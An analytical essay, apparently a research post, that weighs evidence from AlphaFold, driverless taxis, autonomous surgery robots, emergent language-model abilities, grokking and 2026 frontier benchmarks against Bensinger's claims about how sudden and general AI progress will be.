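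The no-precursor claim is about usefulness, so these models are strong evidence against its broad version. They don't refute Bensinger's more demanding version, because AlphaFold does one job in one part of biology, not all the work of a science. The joint-arrival claim is less plausible as a description of AI in general, because separately designed systems succeeded with protein structures in 2020 and weather a few years later, and none has yet succeeded with cells. It could still be true of general reasoners, which none of these systems are. AlphaFold 2 is evidence that AI can cross a threshold sharply in a single skill, while the weather models passed their rivals quickly but by small margins. These models provide almost no evidence about the single-target claim, because a method that predicts proteins without general reasoning can't show whether general reasoning is one thing.

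## Driving and surgery in unstandardised surroundings

AlphaFold and GraphCast only make predictions, and people decide how to use them. In driving and surgery, the machine has to act, and a mistake can kill someone. In his essay for MIRI, Bensinger predicts that people will automate reliable open-heart surgery in ordinary operating theatres, which are messy and not standardised, only after they have built STEM-level AGI, if they automate it at all.

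He expects a general reasoner to manage this before a narrow system does, for much the same reason that evolution produced general intelligence so early in the history of human technology. But Christiano's objection about what evolution was selecting for applies here too, because hospitals would pay a lot for a specialised surgeon and evolution didn't select for one.

Driving isn't one of Bensinger's examples, but it tests the same idea, and there is far more evidence about it.

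### How a driverless taxi works

Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. They work roughly like this:

1. Before opening in a city, the company drives the streets and makes a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights.
2. Each car observes its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It works out its own position by matching what it detects to the map.
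3. Neural networks that have learned from recorded driving pick out the other road users and predict where each might go in the next few seconds.
4. The software chooses a path that avoids the likely movements of everyone else, and keeps revising it as the car moves.
5. If the car can't make sense of a situation, such as a street that police have just closed, it can ask a remote worker. The worker might suggest a way round, but the car still does the steering and braking.

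Bensinger's argument starts from the difficulty of choosing the right level of detail for each problem. Waymo's engineers could make most of that choice in advance, as the designers of a weather model do when they set its grid. For a driver, a van is an object with a size, a speed and a few likely paths, and its cargo hardly ever matters. A car can use nearly the same representation of a van every time, whereas an engineer needs several different representations of a steel beam.

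Waymo also introduces its cars in stages. In July 2026, it announced that its own employees would be the first to ride without a driver in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In Dallas, it admitted people from a waiting list in February and everyone else in August, but it still had to test the cars on freeways before it could take passengers on those roads.

### Miles, cities and crashes

Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's regulator reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are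 Piling Up*). The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there.

Waymo is still small compared with ordinary ride-hailing. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a March 2026 report, put the company at 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, with about 3,000 cars. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, roughly 500 times as many per week.

Waymo's newest safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compiled them from the crash reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The table compares the number of crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. The first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

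| Type of crash, whoever was at fault | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |

That is 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, which include other drivers running into the back of a Waymo car. The overall reductions are almost the same as the 94% and 82% that Waymo (2026) had reported for the 220 million miles up to March.

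The comparison has some weaknesses. The human figures come from police records, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three-quarters. The human figures also leave out freeways. The research has been peer reviewed, but analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring only three or four deaths, too few to show how much the cars reduce them.

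None of these weaknesses looks large enough to reverse the result for injuries. Within their service areas, the cars are very probably safer than the average human driver.

### What still defeats the cars

Liberal.gr reported that two federal agencies were investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. San Francisco was also worried about stuck cars, which police or firefighters sometimes had to deal with.

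The school bus problem is fairly ordinary. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, and engineers can train and test a car on that rule like any other. The stuck cars are better evidence that the systems lack general reasoning, because a person who finds the road blocked can usually think of something to do. Remote workers can work out what to do for a few stuck cars, but they would have much more trouble if hundreds got stuck at once, for example because a power cut had switched off the traffic lights across a city.

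Sceptics think these limits show that the cars lack something essential. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving until 2022, said in October 2025 that the problem was nowhere near solved. He thought the empty driver's seat was a little deceptive, because the companies had partly moved the person out of passengers' sight. Other sceptics point out that safety is only one part of driving well, since a parked car is perfectly safe. They add that a machine that could drive anywhere would be worth a fortune. They also argue that if present methods can't fully master something as routine as driving, they are unlikely to master science.

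The opposite reading is that a narrow system was enough, since the cars carry hundreds of thousands of paying passengers a week but can't do chemistry. Karpathy also called the deployments minimal, but that part of his case has weakened as the service has spread.

The two readings are less opposed than they seem. A Waymo car doesn't have to interpret everything it meets correctly, as long as it detects when it can't, because it can then usually slow down, stop and request help. A person supplies general reasoning for those cases, so the extent of automation depends on how many there are. A company that needs one remote worker for each car has only moved its drivers to an office, but if each worker can look after 50 cars, it has automated nearly all the work of driving.

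Roads are also more standardised than they look. Lanes, signs and signals follow published rules, and most people usually obey them. Driving is therefore good evidence that a machine can act safely in open surroundings without general reasoning, but only where they are fairly regular and stopping is fairly safe, which it isn't for a surgeon who has opened a patient's chest.

### Eight gallbladders

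The best-known result in autonomous surgery comes from Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on eight pig gallbladders that it had not encountered in training, and it succeeded on all eight without a surgeon at the controls. The robot did only one phase of the operation, clipping and cutting the two tubes attached to the gallbladder, although the operation is usually described as removing the organ.

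The robot was a da Vinci, a widely used machine that surgeons normally operate by hand. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that two neural networks controlled it. Every three seconds, the first used recent images from the camera inside the surgical area to select the next instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". The second turned the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

The phase has 17 steps. A robot that completed each step 95% of the time and could never recover from a failure would complete all 17 only 42% of the time. The researchers therefore put much of their effort into recovery. They recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. In some of these, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and showed it how to continue. The first network learned to notice such situations and give a correction like "move the left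 gripper closer to me". The *SRT-H* (2025) project website describes a case in which the clipping tool moved toward both tubes at once and a correction redirected it to one.

The first network chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot succeeded anyway, probably because a poor correction did little harm before the network reassessed the scene three seconds later. Frequent reassessment works when errors are small and reversible, but it would work less well for an error such as cutting an artery.

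The test was much easier than an operation on a living patient. The tissue didn't bleed or move with breathing, and people loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. Eight successes are also too few to establish a high success rate, since a robot that failed 30% of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Roughly 2% of patients die after a routine heart bypass operation, and a robot would need about 150 operations without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower.

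New Atlas reports that the same laboratory's earlier robot, STAR, performed keyhole surgery on a living pig in 2022. STAR relied on a special camera and on markers that researchers placed on the tissue. Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training* reports that Axel Krieger, who leads the work, compared STAR to a car on a carefully mapped route, and the new system to one that can handle "any road, in any condition". This overstates the new system's ability, since it has learned only one phase of one operation. The most successful driverless cars are still closer to STAR in Krieger's comparison, because they drive on carefully mapped routes.

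### Surgery since then

In 2026, researchers moved on to harder tasks, with lower success rates. Heart surgery involves a lot of fine sewing, which takes notably more dexterity than clipping and cutting (*SutureBot*, 2025). *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) tested GR00T-H, a general surgical model, on a 29-step sewing sequence in animal tissue on a laboratory bench. The model was nearly perfect at many of the structured steps, such as picking up the needle and tying knots, but succeeded at cutting only 20–30% of the time. Its success rate averaged 64% across all the steps. On a separate sewing test, it completed the whole task in 25% of attempts.

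Other groups have used robots as surgical assistants. *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026) describes a robot that grasps the bowel and holds it back while a person controls a second instrument, and reports 17 successes in 20 attempts. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) is closer to Bensinger's example because it concerns open surgery. It claims to be the first systematic test of general-purpose imitation learning for assisting surgeons in such operations, but the robot's only task was to manage the thread while the surgeon sewed.

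Surgeons still perform the operations in hospitals. Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Nordqvist (2026) found the same in September in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*.

### One robot model for many tasks

A general-purpose robot model is trained on many different tasks and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. If one method underlies most physical skill, such models should eventually beat specialist models, because practice at folding shirts would also help with bandages. General-purpose models learn from far more data than SRT-H did. *SutureBot* reports that models such as π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, were trained on over a million recorded movements.

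Physical Intelligence showed π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. That breadth is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model would outperform a robot designed for one of those chores.

In surgery, general models have no clear lead over specialised ones. SRT-H, which was trained on a single phase of one operation, completed it in all eight attempts, while GR00T-H, which was trained much more broadly, completed its sewing test a quarter of the time. Sewing is the harder task, so the comparison puts GR00T-H at a disadvantage.

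*SurgeCount* (2026) had more success by combining the two approaches. Its task was to count surgical sponges with two robot arms at the end of an operation, to make sure none is left inside the patient. The system used π0, the predecessor of π0.5, for the movements, and a separate vision-language model to choose among them under a fixed protocol. It placed sponges in order and completed the procedure more often than four systems that went directly from images to movements. Giving the vision-language model the goal and a list of skills without the protocol wasn't enough, so this general model still needed people to specify how to do the job.

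*SurgeCount* also doesn't claim that the system would still work with different lighting, a moved camera or another shape of tray, and ordinary operating theatres differ in just these ways. The surgical numbers all come from controlled tests, so we can't tell from them whether general models beat specialists in unfamiliar workplaces.

### What would count against the prediction

Bensinger's prediction would fail if a robot without the machinery for general science performed open-heart surgery about as reliably as human surgeons, in ordinary hospitals that its developers hadn't specially prepared. This hasn't happened. A robot that removed gallbladders from living patients on its own would be a serious warning sign for him, and that hasn't happened either.

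But the record so far is only weak evidence for Bensinger's prediction. The prediction is about which of two things comes first, and nearly everyone would have expected no robot heart surgeon by 2026, including people who think narrow systems will do heart surgery first.

Two developments could also make Bensinger's prediction hard to judge. Hospitals might standardise their operating theatres to suit a robot, much as Waymo maps a city before opening there. A narrow robot could then do most heart surgery without contradicting his wording, since the surroundings would no longer be messy, but his prediction would lose its practical point. Or a robot surgeon might plan operations with a large general model, as the sponge counter already uses one in a small way. The robot would fit the prediction if that model could also do science at a human level and would refute it otherwise, and people would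 probably argue about whether the model could.

Driving clearly weakens the broad version of the no-precursor claim, because the cars do paid physical work in open surroundings, though only on mapped streets and with human help. Surgery is consistent with Bensinger's narrower version but barely tests it. Driving is also evidence against the sharp-crossing claim. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and the public could first hail driverless cars in 2020, so reaching better-than-human safety took many years, even in a few cities. The joint-arrival claim looks wrong for narrow systems, since driving is years ahead of surgery, but Bensinger makes it only about general reasoners. Driving and surgery provide little evidence about the single-target claim. General robot models could eventually support it, but only if they start to beat specialist systems at the tasks those systems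 were built for.

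## Language-model abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Small chances of failure add up over a long operation, which is why the surgical robot had to learn to recover from its mistakes. They also add up when a language model has to get every part of a long answer right. This effect is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get bigger. If they do, the sharp-crossing claim has some support from the kind of AI that people now use most.

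### Tasks that small models couldn't do

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters, and versions of Google's LaMDA did so until they had 68 billion. Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored about as well as guessing would, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

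Two of the researchers then sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. They labelled 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. No model did better than chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 showed no clear pattern. They found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent. Logic tasks weren't especially likely to be emergent, and arithmetic tasks were less likely to be than they had expected.

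An ability doesn't always appear at the same model size. On 14 of the tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as big, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

They also report that GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design or the training method might be at fault, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. The largest PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3. This shows that failure at one size is weak evidence that an algorithm is missing, though it doesn't refute Byrnes, who thinks language models lack a crucial one.

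### How scoring can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and earns a point only if all *L* tokens are right, its chance of earning the point is *p*^*L*. The same formula applies to any job in which every step has to succeed.

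| Chance of success at each step | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 80% | 11% | practically never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When success at each step rises from 50% to 80%, success at a ten-step job becomes about a hundred times as likely. At 50% per step, a model completes only about 0.1% of jobs, so it will fail every question on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten and seem to have no ability at all.

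Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways:

- They had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, and scored the same answers by two methods. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, performance improved smoothly with size. With a longer test, they found that even the small models got some answers exactly right, and more than chance would explain.
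- They checked which scoring methods had produced the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. Two all-or-nothing methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Wei had labelled by hand.
- They created jumps of their own in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks improved smoothly with size on single digits, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they earned credit only for getting a whole batch right.

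The explanation could cover 92% of the cases, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't show that all of these were illusory, because they could re-score only models whose answers they had. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used a measure based on the probabilities it gave each option.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether exact-match scoring explained the sudden jumps, and found that models too small to score above chance were still getting better at predicting the right answers. They called the scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because three of their tasks still showed a jump when scored with partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may have real emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. *Agentic Large Language Models*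 (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

All-or-nothing scoring also contributes less to abrupt progress than the table might suggest. To go from completing 10% of ten-step jobs to completing 90%, a system has to cut its error rate at each step from about 21% to 1%. For 100-step jobs, it has to cut the rate from 2.3% to 0.1%. Both are reductions of about twentyfold. If errors halve every year, each takes a little over four years, but the rise in completed jobs starts later for the longer jobs. Part of the apparent suddenness in GPT-3 must therefore come from the gaps between the models tested, since there was no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

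In the formula, a single mistake ruins the job. Suppose instead that a system succeeds at 80% of steps, notices half its failures and gets one more try at each of those. Its success rate then rises from 80% to 88% on each step, and from 11% to 28% on the ten-step job. A system that learned to notice its own mistakes would therefore improve at nearly every long job at once. That is a better candidate for a real jump than any effect of scoring, because it changes what the system does.

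### Who pays for nine steps out of ten

A smoother score, such as one that gives partial credit, isn't always better. A payroll program that pays someone £9,831 instead of £4,831 gets three of the four digits right, but it doesn't deserve three-quarters of the credit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, as well as the mathematical form of the score. If customers pay only for complete and correct work, a model becomes much more useful to them when its all-or-nothing score jumps.

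But customers can often use partial work if a person finishes it. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to do each step of a ten-step job, and four minutes to check a step a machine has done. If the machine gets half the steps right, the clerk spends 40 minutes checking and 50 minutes redoing the failures, which saves ten minutes out of 100. At 80% the clerk needs 60 minutes, and at 90% only 50. The savings grow steadily while the machine's chance of completing the job alone rises from 0.1% to 35%.

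The clerk's work changes abruptly when the checking stops. When the machine gets each step right 99% of the time, checks and repairs still take the clerk 41 minutes, although the machine would complete 90% of jobs alone. An employer who can tolerate one failure in ten can then cut the clerk's time to nothing. The machine would have been useful long before that. In surgery, that earlier period of usefulness may never come, because a person can't redo a bad cut and has to stay ready throughout.

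Bensinger remarked that continuous technical improvement need not produce continuous cognitive output, which fits this example fairly well. Success at each step can improve gradually while the machine's unaided output goes from almost nothing to most of the work. He added that even continuous output need not have a continuous effect on the world, and the clerk's last 41 minutes illustrate this. But neither sudden change requires a new algorithm, and anyone who measured the separate steps could have predicted both. Both are also compatible with DeepMind's assumption of continuity, which concerns general capability, not the score on one task.

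### Sudden learning inside a small network

Some jumps happen without any change in the scoring. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks sometimes learned all their training examples, kept failing on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly got nearly all the new ones right. They called this "grokking".

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening inside such a network. The network learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37 because the count starts again after each full turn. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

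The finished network adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number *a* into an angle, *a* × *k*/113 of a full turn. It does this for five different values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. For each *k*, it combines the angles of the two numbers into the angle of their sum. A full turn leads back to the start, so the network never has to subtract 113.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns back by the angle of *c* and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The right answer leaves no angle for any *k*, so it gets the highest possible score, 1, each time.

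If the five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2. With *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answer would score 0.998 and be hard to distinguish from the right one. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. When they deleted the five rotations, the network did no better than chance, but deleting the other 95% of possible rotations slightly improved its performance.

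Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could track it during training. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built up the rotation method while its answers to new pairs were still wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers obscured the general method. A penalty on large parameters eventually removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped suddenly during that removal.

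This resembles the possibility Ruthenis described, in which a general component first appears inside a system that still relies on older habits. It also shows why such a component could be hard to notice. Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already analyzed how a trained network worked. Someone watching a network learn an unfamiliar skill would have seen thousands of training passes without progress on new examples.

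The delay depends heavily on how people train the network. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it can occur even in ridge regression, a simple statistical method that fits a weighted sum to data and penalises large weights. They could lengthen or eliminate the delay by choosing the training settings. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes between fitting the training data, learning the useful feature and reaching high accuracy on new data. A model can have nearly the right value for the useful feature and still give wrong answers because irrelevant features still affect its output.

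Large language models may be less prone to this kind of delay, because they usually haven't memorised most of their training text. They could still memorise particular parts, such as sums, while learning the rest.

### Abilities that start at a threshold

Developers usually track a language model's progress by its training loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that came next. A loss of 2.2, for example, means the model gave the right token a typical probability of about 11%. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions.

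Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve test sets, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, an exam and a set of math word problems in each of two languages, the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain this threshold, at least for the exams. Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option, and it stayed at the level of guessing until the same point. They also used the Brier score, the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident, without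 learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have come from lower confidence, since Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave less extreme probabilities.

The threshold is good evidence that a model can actually lack an ability, rather than have one that the scoring hides. It is weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly, because scores climbed gradually, without a jump, once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models won't necessarily reach new thresholds of this kind.

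Exams and mathematics problems in two languages all had about the same threshold. If each subject needed its own skill, we might expect the thresholds to vary more. But the English exam was MMLU, and an average over 57 subjects can hide large differences. Wei and colleagues found that the largest models had improved much more in the social sciences and humanities than in science and mathematics. Even closely related abilities don't always share a threshold. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that two such recall skills appeared at clearly different losses, though each appeared at nearly the same loss in models of almost every size.

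### Predicting an ability before it appears

Even a steep jump gives people time to prepare if they can predict it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes one way to do so. Researchers take models that are too weak to do a task and train them further on examples of it. The ability then appears in weaker models than it otherwise would, and with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. By extending this pattern back to zero examples, the researchers can estimate how strong a model must be to do the task without the extra training. They tried this on mathematical word problems, among other tasks.

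*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that researchers can forecast when an ability will appear in a particular training run. If such methods work on the largest models, they will weaken the idea that emergent abilities must come as a surprise.

They would help less with the event Bensinger has in mind. To forecast an ability, a developer has to name it, collect examples of it and score the results. This is easy for word problems, but nobody has scored examples covering all of a chemist's work. A developer who tested the separate skills might miss the one that limits the others.

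### Many small jumps or one large one

Training loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, which seems hard to reconcile with sudden learning. One possible explanation, which Schaeffer and colleagues call very interesting, is that predicting text involves many small skills, or "quanta", and that a network learns each of them abruptly. Suppose there are 1,000 such skills, and a network acquires each one at a random moment in a training run of 100 days. It will gain about ten skills a day, usually between seven and thirteen, so its total will rise smoothly, reaching about 500, give or take 16, halfway through.

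There is some evidence that language models can gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied abrupt learning, in which a network's training loss stays level for a while and then drops. This differs from grokking, in which the training loss is already low long before performance on new examples jumps. The study links sudden gains in ability to moments when a network learns which earlier parts of a text to attend to. The timing is partly random, so two models of the same size can gain an ability at different points or not at all. Larger models gain these abilities faster on average. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models.

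An average over many training runs would therefore look smoother than any one run. This matters for the largest models, which are too expensive for a company to train dozens of copies and average the results.

Whether small jumps average out also depends on how much jobs rely on the same skills. If each job needs a few skills of its own, progress across the economy will be smooth. But if nearly every job needs the same missing skill, a model that learns it will get better at all of them at once. Bensinger's general reasoning would be an extreme case of a shared skill, so averaging over other skills would not hide its effects.

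A sudden jump in reasoning might still be almost invisible in the training loss. Suppose a new skill halves the loss on one token in 10,000, perhaps the token that completes a difficult argument. If the loss on those tokens was previously average, the total loss falls by only 0.005%, which is far too little to notice. So a large jump in reasoning could occur while the loss curve stays smooth. But a smooth curve is no reason to expect such a jump, and the many small jumps that researchers have found don't show that a single large one exists.

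The record of language models supports the sharp-crossing claim for some single skills but weakens it as a description of progress in general. Most of the reported jumps could come from how the tests were scored, and improvement after the loss thresholds is gradual. The common threshold for exams and mathematics slightly supports the joint-arrival claim. Jobs that have value only when complete offer a plausible mechanism for the no-precursor claim, but only where people can't easily check and repair a machine's work. The evidence barely bears on the single-target claim. A network did find one rule for all of clock addition, but clock addition has one rule to find, and it isn't clear that chemistry and surgery do.

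## Frontier models of 2025 and 2026

The strongest language models of late 2026 write software, solve research-level mathematics, operate a computer and answer questions in every science. Their developers didn't build a separate model for each job, so these models are the nearest existing thing to the general reasoner that Bensinger describes. Their abilities are hard to assess because companies replace the models every few months and tests soon become too easy for them.

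### Two measures of the same months

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of how well machines learn, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 simple games without instructions. A player has to try actions, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve every game, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people. ARC Prize also counts the actions a program takes on each level and compares them with the median among the people who completed it, so a program that has to try everything to find the solution compares badly.

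The best models scored close to zero when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's revised launch paper reports a score of 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next three scores in the table come from the blog Noqta, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The odds are calculated by treating each score as a probability of success.

| Model | Date | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
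| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 1 to 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 1.5% | 1 to 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% | 1 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

Most of the progress in percentage points came from the last two models, but progress in odds was much more even. The odds rose three- to sixfold with each model.

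The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, covers the same period by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The leading score rose from 162 in April 2026 to 167 in September. According to Epoch, it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point rise would take 4.3 months. This one took 4.4, so the jump is zero by AI Impacts' method. That method can't be used to measure the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

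The two results are compatible. An index of this kind gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A computer looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 165 and each extra point of capability triples the odds of success. A model at 160 would score about 0.4%, one at 165 would score 50%, and one at 167 would score 90%. Anyone watching only that benchmark would report a breakthrough, even if capability had risen by the same amount every month.

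To explain the whole rise on ARC-AGI-3 this way, each point would have to multiply the odds by about 3.2, if the model that set the first score was also at 162. If that model was lower, a somewhat smaller multiplier would be enough.

### Whether the index could show a jump

The fit gives each model its own number, so it doesn't force capability to rise smoothly over time. If a new model did far better than earlier ones on nearly every benchmark, its number would jump. Bensinger expects general reasoning to help with nearly everything, so the index is a reasonable place to look for it. The index's steady rise is evidence that no such jump had happened by September 2026.

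The index is much worse at detecting a jump in one ability. If a model makes a huge gain on one benchmark out of twenty and ordinary gains on the rest, the index's single score will mostly reflect the other nineteen. The index also can't detect an ability that none of the benchmarks test. When a model already scores 98% on a benchmark, a much better model can gain only two more points, so a leap would be visible only on harder tests.

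Revisions to the index would also hide small jumps. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 rather than 167, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166. That two-point change equals about seven weeks of progress, so the index can't show whether a particular model arrived a month ahead of schedule.

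### The software around the model

Astra officially scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A model plays the benchmark's games through a harness, a program that passes it the state of the game and returns its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

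More reasoning made less difference than the harness. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which promotes its own harness, claims that the harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses.

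A player who forgets how a game works between moves has to work it out again each time, however clever they are. Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 therefore seems to have needed no new method of reasoning. It looks like the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, where a record jumped because the weakest component became good enough. But the result also fits Ruthenis's suspicion that language models have much more skill than they can use, so that adding one missing part could release a lot of it at once.

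ARC Prize also found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Its researchers had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The pattern looks like one of Bensinger's "click" moments on the scale of a single puzzle.

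ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but says it is not AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, as Go does, and they don't include objects that break or leak, or people who change their minds.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours completes half the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

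The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer record. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were closer to four months.

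At four months per doubling, models would go from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working year in eight doublings, or 32 months. That is very fast compared with the seventy years of AI research before it. But models would be able to do week-long and month-long tasks first, and companies would have time to sell each version. The trend therefore fits a sudden arrival of human-level reasoning only in a fairly mild sense.

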